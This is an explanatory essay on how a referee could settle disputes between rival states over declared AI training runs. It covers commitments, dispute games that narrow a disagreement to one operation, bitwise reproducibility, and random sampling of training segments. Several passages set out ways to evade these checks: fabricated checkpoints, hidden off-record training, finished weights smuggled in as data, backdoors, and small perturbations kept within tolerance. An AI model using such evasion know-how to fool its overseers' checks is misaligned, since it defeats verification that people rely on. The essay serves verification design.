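# Who Could Referee Disputes Between Rival States over AI Training Claims

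## Why would rival states need a referee for claims about AI training?

Governments that worry about powerful AI models could agree to cap the size of the models anyone trains, or at least to tell each other what they have trained. Either agreement would leave each side with claims from a rival that it has good reason to doubt. A referee would be a person, body or machine that settles disputed points about a training computation, and both sides would agree in advance to accept its answers. No agreement with such a referee existed in early December 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the United States and China had set up a dialogue on AI and agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents. Going by VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement includes the understanding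 on military AI that their presidents reached in November.

### What a training run is

Each AI model at issue consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights, usually starting from random values. In each training step, the developer runs the model on a batch of data and measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that should reduce the error. A training run consists of thousands or millions of these steps.

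*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described the equipment for a large training run as hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, connected by fast links and running for weeks or months. By early 2025, the largest projects were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025). During a run, the developer periodically saves the state of the model and its optimizer. These saved states, called checkpoints, divide the run into stretches that someone else can examine one at a time.

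Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Shavit's figure for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on Shavit's assumptions, so one chip running at full speed would have needed about 3,640 days to train GPT-3, and ten chips about a year. The compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

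People who draft hypothetical treaties like to measure training runs in FLOP because it puts very different runs on one scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use such a threshold in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but say that the size of a run is only sometimes a proxy for the risk of the resulting model.

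### What a state might claim about one

The simplest claim is that a training run stayed under the limit. A state might also claim that it trained only on the data it declared (with no texts on writing cyber-exploits, for example), or that the declared run produced the model it submitted for safety tests. Shavit adds claims about method, such as what fraction of the training steps used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

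These claims are more closely related than they seem. The compute used in a run follows from the model's design and the amount of data it processed, so anyone who could establish which data and code produced a given set of weights could also work out the FLOP. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes the core problem in those terms. A developer must convince a doubter that its final weights W\* came from training on data D\*. If D\* broke the rules, the developer would rather report a different, innocent dataset D.

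In terms borrowed from computer security, the Prover is the state, with its companies, that makes a claim about a training run and must show that it is true. The Verifier is the rival state that demands the evidence. Shavit assumes that the Prover is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which will cheat if it benefits from doing so, but only where it expects still to look compliant. Under Choi and colleagues' definition of a working protocol, the Verifier must accept an honest Prover's record with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject any forgery that an adversary could feasibly compute with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where both δs are far below one half. Neither δ has to be zero, so an honest state can fail an honest check, and that possibility is very damaging between rivals.

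All of this concerns training runs that the Prover has declared. Baker and colleagues separate the accuracy of declarations from their completeness, meaning the absence of secret runs and secret data centres. A referee who settles disputes over declared runs would do little about undeclared ones. Finding those requires other tools, such as counting chips.

### Hashes and commitments

A state can commit to a record without revealing it by using a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash except by guessing.

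Suppose a state wants to fix in advance the order in which it will feed data to its model. It writes the order and a long random string into a file, then sends its rival a hash of the file before training starts. The random string prevents anyone from guessing the contents and testing the guess against the hash. This hash is a commitment, and the rival learns nothing about the data from it. When the rival asks to see the order a year later, the state opens the commitment by handing over the file, including the random string. The rival hashes the file on its own computer and compares the result with the original hash. If the state had changed even one line, the two hashes would differ.

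The same method lets the Prover reveal only some of its training records. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), the Prover arranges hashes of its records in a tree, where each higher hash is computed from those below it, and signs only the top one. It can later reveal the records in one branch and keep the rest secret.

A state can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one. Choi and colleagues give a crude example in which the Prover takes its finished, rule-breaking model and declares that the run *began* with those weights. The commitment only stops the Prover from changing the record afterwards. To find out whether the record is true, somebody has to recompute at least part of the run.

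### Why a rival cannot simply look

Large training runs look much alike from outside. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. He compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or, if run longer and in a different configuration, bomb material. Meters on the chips could record power use and traffic between chips, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board says they could not verify anything internal to the computation. Testing the models that a country sells to the public would miss any it keeps to itself.

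So the Verifier needs access to the weights, data and code, which the Prover most wants to protect. The best reason to doubt that AI needs a referee is the precedent of arms control. Russia admitted American inspectors to its missile sites under the START treaties, and the Soviet Union and the United States checked each other without a referee. But inspectors can count missiles without acquiring one, whereas an inspector with free access to a file of weights may well leave with the model. Baker and colleagues observe that owning weights and algorithms directly confers economic, and perhaps eventually strategic, benefits.

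The Verifier also cannot just repeat the whole run. Shavit gives three obstacles: the Prover would not hand over the ingredients, repeating every run would take as much compute as the originals, and the result would probably not match, because hardware introduces small random differences. Choi and colleagues reduce the compute needed to as little as 1.3% of the original run's by combining light statistical tests with occasional recomputation of a few stretches. They state that their method assumes the Verifier receives the sensitive material and can be trusted to keep it secure. A domestic regulator might meet that condition, but a rival state, almost by definition, does not.

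A referee could help, but rival states would struggle to find one they both trust. Scher and Thiergart consider rerunning parts of declared training runs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak information, but call such infrastructure "a tall order". The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees a case for building checks into the hardware when it is hard to find a third party everyone trusts.

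### A dispute between two invented states

Two hypothetical states, Arvia and Belmark, have agreed to cap any training run at 10²⁶ FLOP and to declare the data for each one. Arvia declares a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100,000 steps. It saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and sent Belmark the hash of each during the run. The agreement allows Belmark to pick one 1,000-step stretch and have its own technicians recompute it, under guard, in a building in Arvia. Recomputing even this 1% of the run takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP, about two and a half times the compute used to train GPT-3.

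Belmark picks the training between checkpoints 41 and 42. Arvia reveals both checkpoints, and their hashes match its commitments. The technicians load checkpoint 41, run the declared 1,000 steps on the declared data, and get weights that differ from those in checkpoint 42.

Belmark's government sees this as proof of cheating and concludes that Arvia trained on something else during those steps, then patched the record afterwards. The suspicion is reasonable, since Choi and colleagues say the easiest way to fake a record is to make up checkpoints and hope that the Verifier lacks the budget to recompute enough of them.

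Arvia's engineers see an error, which is also reasonable, since the technicians' machines may have rounded differently or somebody may have installed the wrong version of a software library. Ordinary hardware can't be expected to reproduce the weights exactly, so the test that Choi and colleagues adopt allows for small differences. It divides the gap between the recomputed and declared weights by the distance the weights moved over the stretch of training, and passes the stretch if the ratio is small enough. An honest state will sometimes fail if the cut-off is strict, but loosening it makes forgery easier.

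Arvia's security service has another theory, that Belmark is trying to steal the model. Only Belmark's technicians watched the recomputation, so only they know whether they did it properly. Belmark is now asking for the neighbouring checkpoints, the data behind them and the full software configuration. An honest investigator would need all of these to tell cheating from error, but a thief would ask for them too.

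The record is the same in all three accounts, and more evidence of the ordinary kind makes the third one worse. Shavit suggests that refusal to cooperate would itself count as a sign of guilt, as it does in a financial audit. That presumption does not resolve the dispute, because Arvia has an innocent motive for refusing. Belmark would punish caution if it applied the presumption, but without it any cheating state could refuse and claim to fear espionage.

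If a referee both states accept reran the computation and leaked nothing, Arvia could no longer complain that its accuser also ran the test. The rerun would also remove some possible errors. A dispute game, a protocol that narrows a disagreement over a long computation to one small step, could reduce how much the referee has to run and see, though someone would still have to run that step.

### Computing the check, judging it, acting on it

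The dispute over checkpoint 42 raises the separate questions of who recomputes the stretch of training, who decides whether a mismatch is a breach, and who responds to a breach.

Given agreed inputs and software, a machine could do the recomputing, and a competent outsider could in principle confirm whether its answer was right. But somebody has to judge the result by reading the agreement, listening to Arvia's explanation about software versions, and deciding how large a gap is too large, which computation can't settle. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list responses that escalate from a request for clarification, through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, to a temporary pause of computing clusters or partial penalties. For serious violations, their options include sanctions and, at the extreme, cyber or military attack, decisions a state is unlikely to leave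 to a technician.

Nuclear oversight already separates verification from enforcement. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council.

Writers on AI verification have mostly concentrated on how to do the checking. *How to Catch a GPU* divides an international agreement into its rules, an institution that resolves disputes and penalises violations, and the technical mechanisms, but analyses only the mechanisms. Baker and colleagues likewise examine protocols but not which organisations should carry them out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes a little further. It defines a verification authority as a group of people responsible for verification, such as a technical body with staff from certain signatory countries,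 and inspectors as its employees. Belmark's nationals might then work for the body that checks Arvia, which could reassure Belmark but alarm Arvia. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists open technical problems, then says that verification could also use expertise in institutional design.

Settling one question does not settle the next. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that even an unambiguously defined condition for relaxing states' limits can be hard to support with evidence that all signatories trust. Conversely, Arvia might accept a trusted machine's finding that the two sets of weights differ, but still deny that Belmark or anyone else has the right to call the difference a breach.

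## How does a dispute game reduce a training run to one small check?

Belmark's technicians recomputed the 1,000 training steps between checkpoints 41 and 42 and got different weights from Arvia's. The mismatch alone doesn't show where the two computations first differed or which side went wrong. A dispute game finds the first operation on which the two sides differ, and the referee checks only that operation.

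### Refereed delegation

Cryptographers developed such games for cloud computing, where a customer with a weak computer pays someone else to run a long program and can't tell whether the answer is right. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013), the customer gives the same program to two or more servers. If their answers differ, the customer can act as referee and find the right one as long as at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

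Two servers that start from the same state and finish in different ones must diverge at some step, which the referee can find by binary search. The referee asks both servers for a hash of their state at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the servers diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The referee then repeats the process within that half. For a program of a million steps, 20 such questions are enough, and the referee then runs the one remaining step itself. Lying about the intermediate states does not help a dishonest server, because the search still ends at a step where both servers report the same starting state but different results. The honest server's result is correct, so the other server's must be false.

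The guarantee assumes an honest party, but we can only assume that rival states are opponents. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) observe in *Refereed Learning* that protocols of this type often seem to work when both parties are strategic and have opposing goals. Their evidence is not a proof but practical use in systems that pay participants for telling the truth.

### Finding the training step

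The original protocol suits ordinary programs, but the state of a training run can take up many gigabytes, and a single step involves a huge number of parallel calculations. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. The referee finds the training step where the parties' results diverged in the first phase, and the operation within that step where they diverged in the second.

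Both parties and the referee have the same program, which fixes the model's structure, its initial weights, the training data and settings such as the batch size. Each party runs the whole program and sends the referee a hash of its final state. If the hashes match, there is no dispute.

The parties save checkpoints at wide intervals during the original run and add finer ones later, only where they need them. Hashing every step would show immediately where their runs first differed, but it would add a lot of time to each step. Hashing the weights and optimizer state took Arun and colleagues about 2.5 seconds for a model with one billion weights and about 15 seconds for one with eight billion.

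Suppose that Arvia and Belmark have each run the same declared program of one million steps, saving a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, and that their final hashes differ. The game then takes three rounds:

1. Each side sends the referee its 100 checkpoint hashes. They match up to step 410,000 and differ at step 420,000.
2. Both sides reload their checkpoint from step 410,000, repeat the next 10,000 steps, and send a hash for every hundredth step. The hashes match at step 413,600 and differ at step 413,700.
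3. Both sides repeat those 100 steps and send a hash for each one. The hashes match after step 413,641 and differ after step 413,642.

The dispute now concerns step 413,642 alone. Each side has repeated 10,000 steps and then 100, for a total of 1.01% of the run. Binary search would have taken 20 rounds. Sending 100 hashes at a time takes fewer rounds and uses almost no bandwidth, since a SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes long.

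With *N* hashes a round, each party repeats a fraction 1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + … of the run. Arun and colleagues put this at under 6% for *N* = 20 and under 1.1% for *N* = 100. More checkpoints need more storage. For an eight-billion-weight model, the weights alone take up a few hundred gigabytes with 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes with 100. The state of Adam, a common optimizer, takes up twice as much space as the weights.

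### Finding the operation

The referee could now rerun step 413,642 itself, but it would need the whole checkpoint and enough memory to train the model. Verde avoids this by treating the step as a graph. Each node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the links carry tensors (arrays of numbers) between operations. The graph covers the whole step: running the model on the batch, working out how each weight contributed to the error, and updating the weights and the optimizer.

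For each node, both parties write a short record that lists the operation and its settings, the nodes that supply its inputs and receive its outputs, and a hash of every input and output tensor. They hash each record and send the referee the hashes in an agreed order. The referee finds the first place where the two lists differ and asks both parties to reveal their records for that place.

A dishonest party might give one account while the referee looks for the step and a different one while the referee looks for the operation. Verde prevents this with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes like the one that lets a Prover reveal only some of its records. Each higher hash covers the pair below it, and the top one is the root. Each checkpoint hash in the first phase is the root of a tree built over the records of the step that led to that checkpoint. When a party later sends its list of record hashes,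 the referee computes the root from the list and compares it with the hash the party gave earlier.

The tree also lets a party prove, with little data, that a record belongs to it. In a tree of eight records, the party reveals the record and three other hashes. The referee combines the record's hash with the first of these, the result with the second, and that result with the third. If the record belongs to the tree, the final result matches the root. A tree of 5,000 records needs only 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. A party could forge this Merkle proof for a record that was never in the tree only by finding two different inputs with the same hash.

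### What the referee decides

The two records for the disputed operation can differ in three ways, and only one of them obliges the referee to recompute anything.

If the parties' records differ in the structure of the graph, one party has used the wrong operation or connected an operation to the wrong neighbours. The referee checks which record matches the declared model.

If the parties disagree on the hash of an input, the referee traces where that input came from. If it came from the starting checkpoint, as a weight does, the referee asks each party for a Merkle proof that its version was in that checkpoint. Both parties have already accepted the checkpoint's hash, so only the honest one can supply a proof. If the input came from an earlier operation in the same step, the referee has the parties reveal the record of that operation and checks which hash appears there as an output. The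 parties agree on that record because it comes before the disputed one.

If the records differ only in the hash of an output, both sides agree on the operation and its inputs but not on the result. The referee then has to do the one-step check, in which it obtains the input tensors from the parties, performs the operation, and compares the result with the two claims. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A referee with very little memory can break the operation down further. The largest operation in most language models splits into multiplications of a matrix by a single column of numbers, each of which needs only dozens of megabytes.

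### What the guarantee covers

Verde guarantees that if one of the parties is honest, the referee accepts that party's output. When *k* parties give *k* different answers, the referee proves *k* − 1 of them wrong, but if every party is lying, it accepts the one false answer that remains. A finding against Arvia would therefore be sound, but it would not show that Belmark had computed everything correctly. If both sides submitted the same wrong answer, no dispute would start.

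Arun and colleagues therefore want parties that are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, such as one in a data centre they share. Rival states are less likely to collude than most companies are, but they could still use the same faulty software library.

The game can catch a false declaration of training data as well as a faulty calculation. Suppose Arvia trained on a forbidden dataset but declared an innocent one. Belmark's honest run on the declared data would end in different weights, and the search would lead to the first step where the undeclared data made a difference. This requires Belmark to have done the whole run, and it is a hard question who would do that when the parties are states. The referee also needs the declared program, including the data, and every honest machine must produce exactly the same bits.

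### Why honest machines disagree

Ordinary hardware does not meet that last condition. Computers store most numbers in training to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

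A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, splits long sums among thousands of parallel lanes. Different models of GPU split them differently, which changes the order of addition and so slightly changes the rounding. Even a one-bit difference gives a completely different hash. If Arvia and Belmark used different hardware, the game would identify the first harmless rounding difference, and the referee would rule against whichever side's chips added in a different order from its own.

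Software settings that make a program repeatable do not solve this. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where the same machine always gives the same result, from bitwise reproducibility, where different machines give the same bits. The "deterministic mode" in common training software provides only determinism. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang and Deng, 2026) likewise notes that two deterministic versions of the same GPU program do not match bit for bit. Yang and Deng built tools that decide whether two compiled programs are bitwise equivalent, for both Nvidia's and AMD's instruction sets. Two states could use such tools to compare their software before a dispute arose.

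Arun and colleagues' remedy is RepOps, a library of operations that add numbers in the same order on every machine. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is an independent sum of products, so RepOps lets the GPU compute the entries in parallel and in any order. It fixes the order only within each entry, where it adds the products one after another.

Chips can also disagree when they perform operations in the same order. Some compute *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two, so RepOps always uses two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. RepOps sets them to zero everywhere because all machines must match the least capable one. Random numbers also vary between chips that start from the same seed, so Donaghy and colleagues compute each one directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

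Fixed ordering slows the computation down because it leaves some of the GPU's parallel capacity idle. Arun and colleagues measured the extra running time on Nvidia GPUs, compared with the same models in PyTorch, a standard software framework, using Nvidia's optimised operations:

| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
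| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The overhead tends to be lower for big matrices, which keep the GPU busy even with the restrictions. On an A100, training Llama-1B reproducibly takes 1.67 times as long as usual. Two parties running it would together use about 3.3 times the compute of one ordinary run, while a cryptographic proof of the same computation would take 10,000 times or more. But the Prover must train in this slower way on every declared run, disputed or not, because its hashes can match anyone else's only if it uses the fixed ordering from the start.

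These measurements were made under conditions very different from those of a frontier training run. RepOps supported only FP32, a 32-bit number format, because chips follow a common standard for it more consistently than for shorter formats. Developers usually prefer the shorter formats, which save memory and time. Arun and colleagues could not train even the eight-billion-weight model in FP32 on the GPUs they had. RepOps also guaranteed identical results only when each party used a single GPU.

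### Training on many chips

When many GPUs share a training step, each computes part of a sum and the system combines the parts, so the order of the additions also depends on how many GPUs there are and how they communicate. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a fix for running finished models. The fix arranges every sum as a fixed binary tree, so that the same pairs of numbers are added in the same order on one GPU or several.

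Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, which also developed RepOps, applied fixed ordering to a complete multi-GPU training run. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 48 Nvidia H100s for 80,957 steps. They fixed the order in which GPUs combine their results and made the order of the training data independent of the number of machines. Anyone can therefore replay any step on a single device, including an ordinary processor, and compare the result bit for bit. At the speeds they report, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a step that took the cluster 28 seconds. They also recorded a hash at every step, which took about six seconds each time. Engineering problems forced them to restart the run from checkpoints several times, and they used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps gave the same results.

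On 48 GPUs, the software processed data at about a fifth of PyTorch's speed, even though it did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit whole numbers to save time. The run was also small. The reported speeds imply that it used roughly 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1.4% of the compute used for GPT-3.

Fixing the order of additions may not be enough for the shortest number formats. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CertiSum* that chip makers round the intermediate results of low-precision multiplications differently, so the same order can still give different bits. Their method makes the order irrelevant. In the 4-bit format they use, every product is a whole number multiplied by a power of two. The chip adds these products in a format that holds 24 significant bits. If the sizes of all the products in a sum, ignoring their signs, add up to less than 2²⁴ in a common unit, no intermediate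 total needs rounding, and every order gives the same answer. CertiSum uses quick upper bounds to check this condition and recomputes exactly any result that fails the check. In one test, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of results.

Rhyner and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight model for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia chips and got identical weights and optimizer states. With the vendors' standard software, the error measured during training differed between the two makes from the first step, and at one point the difference was 20%. CertiSum added 11.8–60.5% to the time per step for the larger inputs, far less than the slowdown in OPEN-1B. But no test used more than four GPUs, and the tests that split sums between GPUs in different ways ran only on AMD chips. The results show that the arithmetic can match across rival manufacturers, but not that it would keep matching for months on a hundred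 thousand chips.

### Agreeing on a tolerance instead

Arvia and Belmark could also accept that honest machines can produce different results and agree in advance on how large a difference to allow. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) built a dispute game on this principle in *TAO* and tested it on finished models rather than on training. They ran each model on four types of Nvidia GPU, recorded the largest differences for each operation, and multiplied them by three to set the limits. A challenger who finds a difference above the limit can start a dispute. The two sides then repeatedly divide the computation until they reach a single operation whose result is outside its limit. Halving it each time takes 11 to 13 rounds.

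At the last step, checking the result against a mathematical bound on the worst possible rounding error can expose gross cheating, but the bound is loose. Attackers who made small changes inside the computation altered the answer of one language model, BERT-large, in up to 58.6% of attempts while staying within the strict worst-case bound. A tighter version, which holds with very high probability, cut the highest success rate on any model to 2.4%. If a result passes this check, a committee recomputes the operation and votes on whether the result is within the measured limits. No attack in the tests succeeded against those limits, and none of 1,000 honest runs per model set off a dispute. But the committee needs an honest majority, whereas Verde's referee can do the last check alone.

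Training gives a cheat more opportunity, because each step builds on the last and a run may have hundreds of thousands of steps. Yao and colleagues did not test whether small permitted deviations could add up over a run of that length. Donaghy and colleagues warn that approximate checks of training could miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour planted in a model), since a few data points are enough to create one.

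Tolerances also weaken the secrecy that hashes provide. Comparing two hashes shows whether two tensors are identical but not how close they are, so a challenger has to see the actual numbers to measure the gap. Yao and colleagues designed TAO mainly for models whose weights are already public. Arvia would have to show Belmark parts of its model's internal calculations round after round.

With bitwise reproducibility, a disputed operation has one correct output, and any competent outsider who repeats it will get the same bits. If the two states accept a tolerance instead, the referee can say only whether a result is close enough. Both Arvia's and Belmark's results might pass, in which case neither side loses. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes a related problem in AI systems whose outputs vary from run to run. Two challengers who test a result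 near the threshold can reach opposite verdicts, and taking more samples does not resolve the disagreement. A cheat whose fabricated result falls inside the accepted region passes every challenge. Arvia and Belmark would have to negotiate the tolerance before they knew which side it would hurt.

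## What would a referee between states have to decide?

In the protocol Arun and colleagues designed, the referee knows the whole training program and both parties have run it. Neither condition holds between Arvia and Belmark. Arvia keeps its program secret and is the only one to have run it, while Belmark has a list of hashes.

### The missing second party

Belmark could become the second party only by running the whole job itself, which would give it a copy of the model that Arvia wanted to protect. Rechecking a sample of the job could replace the full second run. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes that the Prover commit to a record of what its chips do. The Verifier later picks parts of the record at random, and computers with no network connection recompute them in a guarded room at the Prover's data centre.

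Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a version of this for scientists who check each other's models. The trainer divides the run into segments of a fixed number of steps. For each segment, it commits to the full state at the start, the batches of data used and the weights at the end. The checker then reruns a random selection of segments, as Belmark's technicians reran the steps between checkpoints 41 and 42.

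Between states, this rerun would supply the missing second party, but only for the segments drawn. If the computers in the guarded room got a different result from Arvia's, the two sides could play the dispute game over that segment and bring a single operation to the referee. This would protect Arvia against a machine that Belmark had rigged, because the machine's wrong answer would lose the game. But a machine rigged for Arvia could copy Arvia's answer, so no dispute would start and Belmark would have no protection. Cankaya would make copying harder by giving only the inputs to the machine that does the heavy computing and having a small separate device compare its result with Arvia's claim.

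### Drawing segments at random

If a share *s* of the segments is false, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − *s*, and *k* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With 1% of segments false and 300 draws, all the draws miss with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so Belmark would catch Arvia about 95% of the time.

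For 95% confidence of drawing at least one false record, the number of draws needed is roughly 3 divided by the share of records that are false: 30 draws for 10%, 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% of records were misreported, 3,200 challenges would detect the misreporting 96% of the time. Fewer draws may still deter a state that expects severe penalties. In an example from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer who checks 10 of 1,000 blocks of computation has about a 65% chance of finding a corrupt one if 100 are corrupt.

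The length of the run does not appear in the formula, so using shorter segments reduces the compute needed for the same confidence. Arvia's 100 segments of 1,000 steps are far too long, because if one were false, Belmark would have to check 95 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. With 10,000 segments of ten steps each, 300 draws would cover 3% of the run, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly eight times the compute used to train GPT-3.

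Short segments require many checkpoints. Even for a model with eight billion weights, each checkpoint takes up 96 gigabytes with the Adam optimizer's state, and 10,000 take up nearly a petabyte. Hashing them all would take about 42 hours at the speed Arun and colleagues measured. Arvia could commit to all 10,000 hashes but store only every hundredth checkpoint, and recreate the others when Belmark asked for them. But 300 draws would be scattered so widely that Arvia would have to repeat about two-thirds of the run.

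Nguyen and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by drawing segments after each epoch (one pass through the data) and letting the trainer delete the rest. But their formula holds only if the draws stay hidden until the trainer has committed the whole run. If Arvia knew there would be 300 draws and had already seen the last one, it could fabricate everything that followed.

Their measurements roughly matched the formula, but the models had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They also assumed a checker who follows the rules and left dishonest checkers to future work. An alternative method judges a run by statistics recorded at each step and needs no checkpoints, but it failed because forgeries that replayed genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest runs.

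A state can also concentrate its cheating in very few segments. Suppose that halfway through the run Arvia copied its model to a secret cluster, trained it there for another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and put the result back into the record as if ten ordinary steps had produced it. Training would have used 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, well over the cap of 10²⁶, but only one segment in 10,000 would be false, and 300 draws would have a 3% chance of including it.

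Choosing segments less blindly would help. Proof-of-learning, an older method that Arun and colleagues describe, reruns the segments in which the weights changed most. Those would probably include this one, although attackers have beaten the method in other ways. To guard against backdoors, which may also need only a few steps, *Trusting What You Cannot See* recommends checking every training step, but only in the block that takes in the data.

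### A correct computation and a true declaration

Even if every segment passed, Belmark would know only that the declared program, run on the declared data, turns each declared state into the next. Baker and colleagues distinguish a false declaration from a true declaration of training that breaks the rules. If Arvia listed forbidden biological sequences among its data and trained on them, every recomputation would match, so somebody would still have to read the data and decide whether the agreement allows it.

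Some false declarations would pass too, including one that starts the run from weights already trained in secret. The states could prevent this by requiring starting weights generated from a random number that they chose together. Arvia could also hide finished weights in what looked like training data and write a program that copied them into the model. Baker and colleagues would counter this by requiring the program to have the usual parts of a training program, including a short update rule that uses only the gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights). In their example, the rule is limited to 10,000 characters of code. They also suggest tracing a sample of the data to its source, such as a position in a large public dataset, but warn that somebody could have planted a message there.

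The largest gap is still computation that Arvia never declared, because Belmark draws only from declared segments. Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that its verified work leaves too few chip-hours for a violation.

That calculation depends heavily on how efficiently the chips worked, which according to Baker and colleagues can vary from below 1% to around 90% of full speed. Suppose Arvia declares that its run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP occupied 50,000 chips for 93 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The declaration is consistent if the chips worked at 20% of full speed. If they worked at 40%, the run took only 46 days, which left enough time for a secret run of the same size. One of Baker and colleagues' options is to assume that the Prover used its chips as efficiently as possible. Under that rule, an honest state with slow software would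 have to explain weeks of chip time that its declared run did not appear to need.

The results of a secret run also have to leave the data centre. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes checking for this with random challenges to a cluster's outputs. The better a permitted computation predicts each output, the less room there is to hide other information in it. But both this check and compute accounting apply only to data centres that Belmark knows about.

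### Six tasks for the referee

A referee for such a system would have to do much more than one calculation. In the table, a "captured" referee is one that either state secretly controls.

| Task | Could anyone repeat it? | What could a captured referee do? | What settles it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the numerical standard and approve the program | The standard, yes; the program, only people allowed to read it | Approve a program with a hidden shortcut | Mostly judgement |
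| Confirm that the commitments came from the monitored hardware | No | Vouch for hashes from a different machine | Judgement of physical evidence |
| Hold the commitments | Yes, if both states keep copies | Replace or lose a hash, if it has the only copy | Arithmetic |
| Keep time | No, but both states can keep logs | Backdate a hash or reveal the draws early | Arithmetic if the logs agree, otherwise judgement |
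| Run the one-step check | Yes, given the inputs | Give a false result or leak the inputs | Arithmetic |
| Announce the result | Both states can watch the same message | Suppress, delay or distort it | Arithmetic for a match, judgement for what a mismatch means |

*Standard and program.* The states could publish the number format, the order of additions and the library of operations, and any competent engineer could test them. But Arvia keeps its training program secret, so only the people admitted to read it could look for a routine that copies in finished weights, and no calculation could show that they had searched thoroughly enough. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI model could inspect the code, or that mathematicians could prove properties of it. The states would then have to agree on which model to use, or accept the severe limits that formal proofs put on how engineers write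 programs.

*Origin of the commitments.* Arvia could train a harmless model in another building and send Belmark that model's hashes while the monitored cluster did something else. Cankaya and colleagues propose network taps that hash the traffic on every wire into and out of the data centre, but they assume that someone guards the building and makes sure no wire bypasses the taps. If an inspector checks the cables in March, nobody can repeat that observation in June. A captured referee could probably do the most damage here, because every later calculation would confirm that the record was accurate, even though it came from the wrong machine.

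*Custody.* The hashes of 10,000 checkpoints take up only 320 kilobytes, so each state can keep the full list and compare it with the other's copy. Arvia also has to keep the data behind the hashes. Under Cankaya's rules, the Prover fails a challenge outright if it can't produce the data or the data doesn't match the hash.

The draws must come after the commitments. If Arvia knew in advance which 300 segments Belmark would draw, it could compute those honestly and make up the other 9,700. Nguyen and colleagues take their random numbers from something that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the next block of a blockchain (a public, shared ledger). Two states could instead each commit to a secret number, then reveal both and use the sum to choose the segments. Neither could steer the choice without knowing the other's number, but they would need a rule for what happens if one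 state refuses to reveal its number.

Each state can also log when a hash arrives. Cankaya leaves timestamps out of the messages because a timestamp's last digits could carry stolen data. A steady stream of hashes makes the hidden training described above harder, because if Arvia paused the declared run for weeks to use the same chips, both logs would show a gap. If the two logs record different times, though, arithmetic can't show which clock was right.

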